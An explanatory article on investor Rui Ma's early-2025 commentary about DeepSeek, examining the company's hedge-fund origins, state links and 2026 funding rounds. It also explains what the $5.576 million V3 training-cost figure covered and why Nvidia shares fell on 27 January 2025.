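# Rui Ma and Tech Buzz China on DeepSeek in early 2025

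## Who Rui Ma is and what she said as DeepSeek became famous

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst who founded Tech Buzz China, an English-language outlet on Chinese technology. It began in 2018 as a podcast and has since added a newsletter, a research service and trips to China for investors. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with two language models, V3 and R1, and Ma was among the people who explained it to readers outside China. Her current views on Chinese AI are easy to find in her interviews and her research on the country's laboratories, but her views from the weeks when DeepSeek became famous are much harder to establish. The dated record from the release of V3 on 26 December 2024 to the end of March 2025 consists of two posts, one from 27 January and one from 14 March.

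### From investment banking to Tech Buzz China

Ma comes from China but grew up in the United States, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. She later spent eight years in Shanghai and Beijing working in real estate, media and technology, according to TechNode's *Author Archives*. Before she turned to start-ups, she spent ten years in finance. According to ChinaFile's *Rui Ma*, she worked on company takeovers and private equity deals in China and Silicon Valley for Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and the Raine Group. Speakers Connect, an agency for conference speakers, says she also studied at Tsinghua University, INSEAD, the University of Illinois and Harvard.

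She then moved from large transactions to very young companies, as an investment partner at 500 Startups, a venture capital firm now called 500 Global. According to AngelList's *Invest with Tech Buzz China*, she was in charge of China there. The biographies agree on all of this, but they are not independent confirmations. ChinaFile's biography and The Wire China's columnist page, *Rui Ma*, share whole phrases, so both probably draw on a text that Ma supplied. None of the published biographies dates the individual jobs.

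In *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*, a Telum Media interview during the pandemic, Ma recalled telling Kevin, the founder of the Chinese technology news site Pandaily, about the American craze for podcasts in 2017 and suggesting that he start one. Many months later, he still had no host and asked her to try. Ma and her co-host, Ying Lu, released *Tech Buzz China by Pandaily* every other Friday, and most of its listeners were in the United States and Southeast Asia. They wrote a full script for each episode, which let them record separately once the pandemic stopped them from meeting.

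Ma had no background in journalism and told Telum Media that she did not consider herself a typical journalist. "I'm not breaking news," she said. Most of her sources spoke off the record, and she saw the show as a more entertaining version of the research she would do as an investor. She chose subjects she thought would matter to investors and entrepreneurs outside China, and occasionally ones that other outlets had misreported. She never invited company representatives because she worried about objectivity. If she still followed that rule in 2025, she would not have had DeepSeek's staff as guests.

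Over time the podcast became the centre of a small business. AngelList, a platform for start-up investing, describes Tech Buzz China as a community for investors and entrepreneurs, and hosts an investment syndicate that Ma runs under the same name. (In a syndicate, a lead investor finds a deal and others invest alongside.) The syndicate backs companies whose Chinese founders want to sell abroad, with one deal expected each year. Ma therefore earns part of her living from foreign interest in Chinese technology, which could influence her comments on it. The newsletter, *Tech Buzz China Insider*, dates from about 2022. Its entry in the Reletter directory lists a partner company, Six Degrees Intelligence, and credits Weijin Research as a writer beside Ma, so an unsigned passage in the newsletter does not necessarily express her opinion.

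AI was a fairly new subject for Tech Buzz China when DeepSeek became famous. Ma told the podcaster Bernard Leong (2026), in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, that at least half of the outlet's research in 2023 was probably still about e-commerce and similar platforms. By the time of the interview, in October 2026, the research was almost exclusively about AI, robotics, new energy and some semiconductors. She did not say when the focus changed.

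When Leong asked what Ma had been doing since they last spoke, in 2023, she said she had spent two years overseeing sales and some limited operations at a very small AI start-up in Silicon Valley. She did not name the company. The most likely candidate is AlphaWatch.AI, where the venture capital firm NFX's investor directory lists her as an "Advisor", though advising a company and running its sales are different jobs. The directory can't be used to date the role, because it marks nearly all her positions as "Present", including an investment banking analyst job at Merrill Lynch that she left long ago. The timing is a guess, but if the two years began in 2023, she was selling AI to businesses when R1 came out, which would have given her a practical view of what companies were paying for models.

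### V3, R1 and the app

Liang Wenfeng, who also ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the Hangzhou-based company DeepSeek in 2023. It builds language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write code. DeepSeek had released models since its first year, and specialists followed them, but the wider public noticed only after two releases less than four weeks apart.

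The first was V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek published with a technical report on 26 December 2024. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, V3 beat two leading American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on key benchmarks and did exceptionally well in coding and mathematics. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the network's many parts run for any given piece of text, which saves computing time.

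V3 also had open weights, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could download the numbers the model had learned in training and use them to run or adapt it. DeepSeek forbade some uses, such as military ones and those that harm minors. Many press reports called the models "open source", but in software that term usually means publishing everything needed to rebuild a program, and a company can release a model's weights while keeping its training data private. DeepSeek's own app stored foreign users' data on servers in China, but an American company could avoid this by running the downloaded model on its own machines.

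R1 followed on 20 January 2025, after a preview in November. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before answering. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that a model learns to do this when it is trained on problems such as mathematics and coding puzzles. It learns to break them into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies, without anyone having to write those strategies out for it. Karpathy pointed to DeepSeek's R1 paper for examples.

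Charles Mok wrote in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that V3 was on par with GPT-4o, and R1 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at a small fraction of the price. Mok is a research scholar at Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator.

Most people met R1 through a phone app. The app displayed the model's reasoning before each answer, which set it apart from ChatGPT at the time. By 25 January users had downloaded it 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in the iPhone app stores of the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Australia, Canada and Singapore. These figures come from the market tracker App Figures, as reported in a Bloomberg explainer of Monday 27 January, Rai and Purnell (2025), *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?* That day, technology shares fell sharply and DeepSeek's service had a major outage.

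Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Goes Quiet For Lunar New Year After AI Shock* reports that DeepSeek also released Janus-Pro, a family of image-generation models, at midnight on Monday and then shut for the holiday. University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) gives 28 January as the release date of a model that handles images as well as text, which is probably Janus-Pro.

The English-language press gave readers some wrong basic facts about DeepSeek that week. Macao News' *Shenzhen-based AI startup DeepSeek catches Silicon Valley off-guard with tech breakthrough* (2025) put the company in the wrong city and gave its age as three years. Rai and Purnell called it "just over a year old", though they also gave the correct founding year. This left room for someone who read Chinese and had followed China's technology companies for years.

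### The post of 27 January

Ma's first dated comment on DeepSeek is from that Monday. She joked on X that sudden fame would spoil the New Year holiday for DeepSeek's staff, and recalled that the company had released its V3 report around Christmas. These are her only documented remarks from that day.

The joke depends on the timing of Lunar New Year, when Chinese families gather and many people travel a long way home. In 2025 Lunar New Year's Eve fell on Tuesday 28 January, and the public holiday lasted until the following Monday. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of the American charts, and its servers had failed under the new traffic, just as its engineers were due to leave. Ma was also right that the report had come out around Christmas. It was published on 26 December, a working Thursday in Hangzhou, when many American researchers were on holiday. It is uncertain whether she meant to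 compare this interruption of the American holiday with the interruption of the Chinese one a month later.

The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek did take its holiday, contrary to the joke. Mok described the Hangzhou headquarters as deserted and the company as having gone into "holiday mode", and Silicon UK reported a shutdown after Janus-Pro. Somebody must have kept the service running, since demand was still growing, and engineers could have been working from their parents' homes.

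The post is weak evidence that Ma had followed DeepSeek before it became famous. She mentioned the V3 report, which was a month old and had circulated mainly among specialists, while most newcomers to the story in late January started from R1 or the app. But the date of V3 was easy to look up by 27 January, and other explainers that week also went back over DeepSeek's earlier models. Neither of her two dated posts comes from December or from the week between R1's release and the fall in share prices, so there is no basis for crediting her with foreseeing the shock.

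The joke also offered no analysis. Other English-language writers on China were publishing longer pieces at about the same time. On 28 January the newsletter ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek the view from China*, translated notes from a closed-door session that Shixiang, a Chinese venture capital firm, had held two days earlier with dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders. One of the attendees' main conclusions was that demand for computing power would stay strong. Ma took no position on that question in her remarks of 27 January, or on what DeepSeek had spent and which chips it had used.

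### How far her comments travelled

The available evidence does not show that Ma's commentary from these weeks was "widely shared." Neither of the two posts comes with a count of views or reposts. No known press article from the period quotes her on DeepSeek, and the Bloomberg explainer published on the day of her joke quoted Liang and the American investor Marc Andreessen. The post may still have reached a large audience on X.

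A better-documented case of specialists sharing her work comes from later in 2025 and concerns another company, the Chinese internet group Tencent. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeff Ding recommended a thread in which she had translated and summarised notes about Tencent, and introduced her as "editor at Tech Buzz China". This suggests that people who follow Chinese AI for a living read her posts, but it is not evidence of how many people saw the one of 27 January.

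Ma and her colleagues almost certainly wrote more than these two posts. *Tech Buzz China Insider* has averaged about an issue a week since it began, which would make roughly thirteen issues between V3's release and the end of March, and some of them may well have discussed DeepSeek. Her later interviews cannot show what she was saying at the time. When she spoke to Leong in October 2026, for instance, she placed DeepSeek among the "cost curve rebels" in her map of Chinese laboratories, but she had watched the company for 21 more months by then, so the label may not reflect her earlier view.

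The next dated item after the joke is a post from 14 March, more than six weeks later, about DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund and what the company was trying to achieve. By then the holiday was long over and share prices were no longer the main news about DeepSeek.

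## DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund and its aims as a company

In her post of 14 March 2025, Ma presented DeepSeek as a research effort rather than a business, writing, "You're either selling AI or researching ASI" (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability). By then, people outside China were describing DeepSeek as a hedge fund's side project, a company from nowhere, or an arm of the Chinese state. Ma's argument depends partly on which description is right, because a company's aims are hard to separate from who funds it.

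### A hedge fund's side project

DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, and the chips it used to train language models were left over from the fund's trading. DeepSeek was not a side project for the traders, though it is usually described as one.

Liang founded High-Flyer in 2016 with two classmates from Zhejiang University. It is a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose what to buy and sell. That October it began trading on positions picked by a neural network running on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In May 2023 Liang told Waves, a brand of the Chinese business news site 36Kr, that his team had started with a single GPU and had about 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000.

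High-Flyer housed its GPUs in its own computing clusters, called Fire-Flyer. The first cost about 200 million yuan and had about 1,100 GPUs. The fund began building Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021 with a budget of 1 billion yuan. By then it was buying Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, and it acquired about 10,000 of them. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the A100 to China, so a Chinese start-up founded in 2023 could not legally buy A100s, which High-Flyer already owned.

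Liang told Waves that quantitative investing alone would have required very few GPUs, and that he bought the rest mostly out of curiosity about what AI could do. If so, the extra GPUs were not left over from trading. But no one has shown that High-Flyer was planning a language-model company in 2021 either. It announced its research into artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April 2023 and registered DeepSeek as a separate company that July. Liang said the work had no direct connection with finance.

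Waves interviewed him again in July 2024, and ChinaTalk later published an annotated translation. The interviewers described a founder who spent his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, which suggests he did not treat DeepSeek as a side project. In its introduction, ChinaTalk described DeepSeek as fully funded by High-Flyer, with access to the fund's clusters.

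The number of chips DeepSeek had by 2024 is disputed. ChinaTalk cited a guess by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation after the A100. At a meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang gave a much lower figure, computing power equal to about 20,000 H-series chips, according to Ifeng Tech's *Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character funding meeting* (2026), a digest of the leaked transcript. Even the lower figure is far too large for a fund to have accumulated by accident. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since Patel counted chips, some of them possibly weakened versions made for China, and Liang gave an equivalent in computing power.

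### A company from nowhere

In January 2026 Ma said that DeepSeek had come "out of left field", when many people in China had expected Zhipu, an AI start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, to lead. This is a milder claim than the second popular story, that DeepSeek had no record before January 2025. Her remark was about expectations, and a company can be well known in its industry even if nobody expects it to lead.

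DeepSeek was well known in its industry by May 2024, when it released its V2 model and started a price war. V2 cost about 1 yuan per million tokens to run (a token is a word or part of one). According to Waves, this was about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the saving came from two changes to the model's design. One was multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has processed so far, so that it takes up only 5 to 13% as much memory. The other was the mixture-of-experts design that V3 also uses.

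Zhipu cut a price five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang dismissed Zhipu's cut as covering only an entry-level product and said ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek with a flagship model. He said that he had not meant to start a price war, that DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs, and that the reaction surprised him.

So the company many people expected to lead was already responding to DeepSeek eight months before R1. Specialists abroad had noticed DeepSeek too. Waves quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, on the quality of its staff, and reported that the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. ChinaTalk published its translation in late November 2024, about two months before technology shares fell, and called DeepSeek the Chinese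 AI lab to watch.

Ma's remark still has some merit. Waves called DeepSeek the most discreet of China's seven large-model start-ups. At the time of the July 2024 interview, DeepSeek had no consumer app and had not raised money, and investors usually hear about companies through fundraising. Someone ranking start-ups for investors could easily have put Zhipu first. But Ma made the remark a year after the event, and there is no dated comment from her in 2024 to compare it with.

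Backing Zhipu was a reasonable decision, at least financially. In June 2026 the stock market valued it at $95 billion, compared with about $59 billion for DeepSeek, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

### An arm of the Chinese state

This could mean that the government owned DeepSeek, paid for it or told it what to do. The evidence on each is different.

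Company filings from 2024 showed that Liang controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. High-Flyer funded the company, which took no outside investment until 2026. In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been.

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's draft annual work report. The premier holds such meetings every year, with guests from business, science, education and other fields. The invitation shows that officials thought highly of DeepSeek a week before the American stock market reacted to it, but it doesn't show that they ran the company.

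In a submission to the White House on AI policy on 13 March 2025, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but gave no subsidy figures or ownership records. Its main concern was that Chinese law allows the authorities to demand users' data, which is true but applies to every company in China. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and was asking for restrictions on Chinese models.

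Better evidence of state control came the next day, 14 March, when The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, that High-Flyer was holding some of their passports, and that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. If this is accurate, the state had real power over DeepSeek that was not visible in ownership records. But these restrictions came after DeepSeek's success, and there is no public evidence that officials chose its research or paid for V3 and R1. The best reading is that DeepSeek in early 2025 was a private company that the state had begun to guard as a national asset.

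### "You're either selling AI or researching ASI"

Ma's post appeared on the same day as The Information's report, but it concerned a different question. The evidence she offered was DeepSeek's job listings, which showed engineers and no sales staff. To get from there to her conclusion, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. A company advertises the jobs that its plans require.
2. DeepSeek was advertising for engineers and not for sales staff.
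3. DeepSeek was therefore not trying to sell AI.
4. An AI company either sells AI or researches ASI.
5. DeepSeek was therefore researching ASI.

Only the listings and the slogan are hers. The other steps are needed to connect them.

Her observation about the listings fits what Liang said later. At the investor meeting in May 2026, he said that a few people could maintain DeepSeek's API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models. He said it needed no salespeople and had no customer service, because users came by themselves (Ifeng Tech's collection of his remarks, *What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?*, 2026). DeepSeek never officially confirmed the leaked transcript, as Feng noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026). However, institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told the reporters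 Li Lei and Wen Menghua that it was genuine (*What did Liang Wenfeng discuss for 3 hours and 44 minutes?*, 2026).

The same remark undermines the idea that DeepSeek wasn't selling AI, since the company was doing so without any sales staff. In the collection published by Ifeng Tech, Liang says that DeepSeek has always been commercialising, but that this is not its goal. Its terms were not especially charitable. According to Li and Wen, he told the investors that DeepSeek sets API prices to recover the cost of the equipment in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. He added that it could double its prices and lose little business. A company trying to make as much as possible would have doubled them, which supports Ma's view of DeepSeek's priorities.

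Job listings are also an unreliable guide to a company's aims, as DeepSeek's recruitment in 2026 shows. According to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026), the company announced in June that it planned to at least double the staff of every department, with roles including product management. Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, for the state-run Global Times, that DeepSeek advertised about 150 posts in September, all in engineering and none in AI research. Someone who inferred DeepSeek's aims from that list, as Ma did from the March 2025 list, would have to conclude that the company had given up research.

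The recruitment suggests that products have become more important. In October DeepSeek merged the teams behind its website, app, developer platform and agent software into a product department and began urgently recruiting product managers and designers, according to Ifeng Tech. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.) By December it was recruiting for teams working on agents for office tasks and for operating a computer, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026). The product department makes it hard to describe DeepSeek as research only, though none of these accounts mentions a sales post, so Ma's observation may still be literally true.

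The slogan is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI on a large scale, do research aimed at AGI or beyond, and have the strongest models. Liang praised all three to his investors as the most efficient companies in the field, which would be strange if selling AI ruled out serious research.

Research and product development can even be the same work. Liang said that DeepSeek's models were meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that helps its own developers is the fastest way to AGI. He therefore prioritized coding agents, which write and test programs. Penghui Li (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* that these agents could improve both DeepSeek's products and its research.

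Ma's argument holds up better in a more modest form, which is that a company short of chips has to choose how to use them. A GPU answering customers' questions cannot train the next model at the same time. Liang estimated that DeepSeek was chasing the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, and he thought the company had probably been right not to push for consumers in 2025. He compared the opportunities of the moment to sesame seeds and the later ones to a watermelon. The tradeoff is only partial, though, because revenue from customers can pay for more chips.

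Ma called DeepSeek's goal "ASI". Liang usually says AGI, but his plan goes further than matching people. He expects models first to learn continuously from experience, as people do, and then to develop their own successors, with robots as the last stage.

### How the money changed in 2026

When Waves asked about financing in July 2024, Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. This was consistent with Ma's description of DeepSeek as a laboratory with a wealthy parent company and no need for customers. Less than two years later, he was seeking tens of billions of yuan from outside investors.

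The first funding round closed in June 2026 at around 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) and valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. Jiang reported that Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. The state's main semiconductor fund did not lead the round, despite speculation that it would. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek completes funding round of over 50 billion yuan* (2026). The state-owned national AI industry fund invested 1 billion. In July, Eastmoney reported that the company's registration records showed this fund owning about 0.28% of DeepSeek, and the vehicle that holds the other outside investors' shares owning about 8.5%.

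A second round followed within months. In October the press reported that Tencent was backing DeepSeek again, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described the company presenting its plans to investors while expanding quickly. The round has since closed, though DeepSeek has not announced the amount. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, published on 20 November, identified the new investors from registration records. Their vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which is now valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). This implies an investment of about 106 billion yuan, close to the final target of 105.5 billion given in earlier reports.

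Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, but state-linked money was more prominent than before. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each provided about 7.7% of the vehicle's funds, which gives each of them roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Telecom provided a smaller share. Together with the national AI fund, these state-linked investors own less than 5% of the company. "Private" is therefore a less complete description of DeepSeek than it was in early 2025, but these stakes are far too small to give the state control through ownership. Outside investors from both rounds together hold about a quarter of DeepSeek.

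The fundraising fits poorly with Ma's slogan, but it doesn't refute what she said about DeepSeek in 2025. Liang needed the money largely for research. He told investors that even if DeepSeek spent all 50 billion yuan, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He also said that DeepSeek was still very far from turning completely to commerce, and that the founding staff had never thought about a stock market listing. Investors, rather than customers, can pay for the research, as High-Flyer once did.

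But investors of this kind expect a return, and Liang spoke of several hundred million dollars in revenue from businesses in 2026 and a possible net profit in 2027. At worst, he said, selling API access alone could support a listed company. In 2024 Waves had described DeepSeek as the only one of the seven start-ups to give up the "want it all" approach of pursuing both research and commercial products. When investors asked Liang two years later how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets, he said he wanted both and now thought DeepSeek could manage them.

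## What DeepSeek's training cost figure meant and why markets fell

In January 2025, most people outside China knew nothing about DeepSeek's finances except that it had supposedly built a rival to OpenAI's models for less than $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3 and covers the price of computing time for the final training run. Many readers took it for the whole cost of R1, or even of DeepSeek. On 27 January, investors sold shares in the chip maker Nvidia because they feared AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and the company lost about $589 billion in market value that day.

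### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 processors, which uses 2,048 GPU-hours every hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China under American export rules. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so this main stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million GPU-hours and a little under two months. Two short stages followed. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

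2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay this rent. The assumed rent is an estimate of what the training run's share of the chips' time cost.

The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see whether it matters. The calculation also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the full price of the cluster DeepSeek had to buy before it could train anything. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training probably do not include the time spent making that model.

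Other developers have described the work that surrounds a final training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of how training costs are usually reported, but gives the elapsed time of its own training instead. At $2 per GPU-hour, that training would have cost $2.75 million. The developers also had to run multiple experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good answers). Another stage needed about 18 hours per run but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

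### Four different amounts

Public discussion in January 2025 mixed up V3's final-run cost with three other amounts.

| Amount | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.576 million | Computing time for the released model, at an assumed rent |
| R1's added training | $294,000 | Computing time to turn V3 into a reasoning model, at the same rent |
| Total spending on chips | About $2.5 billion, by one outside estimate | Servers and their operation, shared with High-Flyer |
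| Price to users | $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output | What DeepSeek charged other companies for its service |

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, argued that the company withheld the figure because it would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its story suggested. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated the cost at roughly $1 million, using details in the R1 paper.

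DeepSeek published its own figure for R1's training cost in September 2025, alongside the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two main runs on 512 H800s. The first took about 198 hours and produced R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The second took about 80 hours and produced R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If these figures are accurate, R1's training was far too small to reveal whether DeepSeek had a hidden stock of chips. The total again leaves out preparatory work, including experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

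The new figure led to another round of misleading headlines, such as CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. R1 is V3 with further training, so someone starting from nothing would have to pay for both. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, made this clear in the text, although its subheading gave the cost as $300,000. The training costs of V3 and R1 total $5.87 million.

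Patel and colleagues estimated total spending from their count of around 50,000 Hopper chips, which included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million, for a total of about $2.5 billion. This total depends heavily on the chip count and would be much smaller using Liang's lower figure. It is also not the cost of V3, because High-Flyer used these GPUs for trading too, and a company can use the same chips to train many models and answer customers' questions. V3's final run used about 4% of the estimated 50,000 GPUs for two months.

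The price to users is very weak evidence about any of this. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output, about 27 times what DeepSeek charged for R1. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to profit margins, which it thought were large at OpenAI and very small at DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and pointed out that Google had released a comparable reasoning model a month earlier at a lower price. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* explains that a provider can also lower its cost per token by handling more users at once on the same GPUs, though this slows the service for each user.

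### "$6 million in all" and "psyop"

The $6 million figure covers only DeepSeek's final training run, not the full cost of developing a rival to OpenAI's models. It isn't comparable to OpenAI's entire budget, which includes staff, failed experiments, data centres and the cost of serving ChatGPT's users. Fortune made this comparison in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model* (Lim, 2025), for example, when it told readers that DeepSeek competed with the big companies "at a fraction of OpenAI's budget".

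Comparing final training runs still favours DeepSeek, but by a smaller factor. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as V3. At $2 an hour, that would be roughly $62 million. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, and observed that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense.

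At the opposite extreme, others dismissed the number as propaganda. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American defence company Anduril, called it "bogus" and a Chinese "psyop" (a psychological operation, meant to manipulate an adversary's beliefs). Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, replied that the number was sound but people were misusing it, and that "we mostly did this to ourselves".

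Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, also used the word that week, but he was talking about the models. Lim reported that analysts saw the burst of Chinese releases before Lunar New Year as a coordinated answer to recent American announcements, above all Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. The dates do not fit this well for DeepSeek, which released V3 almost four weeks before Stargate was announced and R1 the day before. Wang also argued that DeepSeek's approach was reverse engineering for efficiency and could not lead to AGI. That judgment about research would not make the cost figure false.

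Anyone can check the figure roughly, because DeepSeek published the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that this was about 23% of the theoretical capacity of 2,048 H800s over the 55 days of pre-training. If DeepSeek had hidden a large part of the computing time, the percentage would have been suspiciously high. Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much, and suggested that the chips spent much of their time passing data to one another, a known problem with mixture-of-experts models.

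*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. A final run of this size is not extraordinary. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, a smaller open-weights model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

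These checks rely partly on DeepSeek's own claims. The number of active parameters is visible in the released model, but the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens and the type of chip come from DeepSeek alone. The company also had an interest in reporting a low cost. Mok thought it had chosen the accounting method that made it look most economical, and its report repeats the low cost several times. But the report also states, directly after the total, that the figure excludes the cost of research, which a company trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to disclose.

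A better objection is that DeepSeek may have saved money by learning from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's training data came from those models. If so, OpenAI had paid part of the cost of V3 and R1. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and would have included AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that no copying had occurred, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that it probably worked without it.

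### The fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares closed 16.91% lower on Monday 27 January 2025, though Mok gives 18%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3%. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% from that lower price the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

The cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so the figure alone cannot explain why markets fell that Monday. The difference by then was the attention the app had brought to DeepSeek. Apple's shares rose more than 3% the same day, so investors were not simply abandoning technology. Mowshowitz argued that Apple rose because it needs good models that run on phones more than it needs to own the best one.

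The usual explanation for the fall is that investors doubted AI companies would keep buying so many chips. If a laboratory could match OpenAI with 2,048 weakened GPUs, the planned data centres looked excessive. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that traders might also expect tighter restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, or think that a free model this good would make it harder for some American laboratories to raise money. No one has shown how much each fear contributed.

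Some of the surprise came from comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, and a faster estimate of tenfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At those rates, matching a seven-month-old model should take about 45% or 26% of the original computing. DeepSeek beat the trend if its rivals really spent tens of millions of dollars, but some fall in training cost was expected.

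### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

The case for selling Nvidia assumes that people will use about as much AI as before when it becomes cheaper. If so, a tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the number of chips needed by 90%.

The counterargument is the Jevons paradox, which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked on X as markets reacted to DeepSeek. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using in many more places.

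Whether the paradox applies depends on how strongly customers' use of AI responds to price. If AI becomes *k* times cheaper to run because each use needs only 1/*k* as much computing, and the saving reaches customers, use grows by a factor of *k*^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total demand for computing then changes by a factor of *k*^(ε−1), which is an increase only if ε is greater than 1. After a tenfold improvement, the world would need about three times as many chips if the elasticity were 1.5, and about a third as many if it were 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, demand for chips would not change.

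OpenAI's leaders made a separate argument about training, which did not depend on growth in the number of users. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company could now improve models through both pre-training and reasoning, and intended to spend heavily on both. On this view, a better method makes every additional chip more valuable, because a laboratory with ten times as many chips can use the same method to build a better model. Both this argument and Nadella's came from people who were asking investors to pay for data centres.

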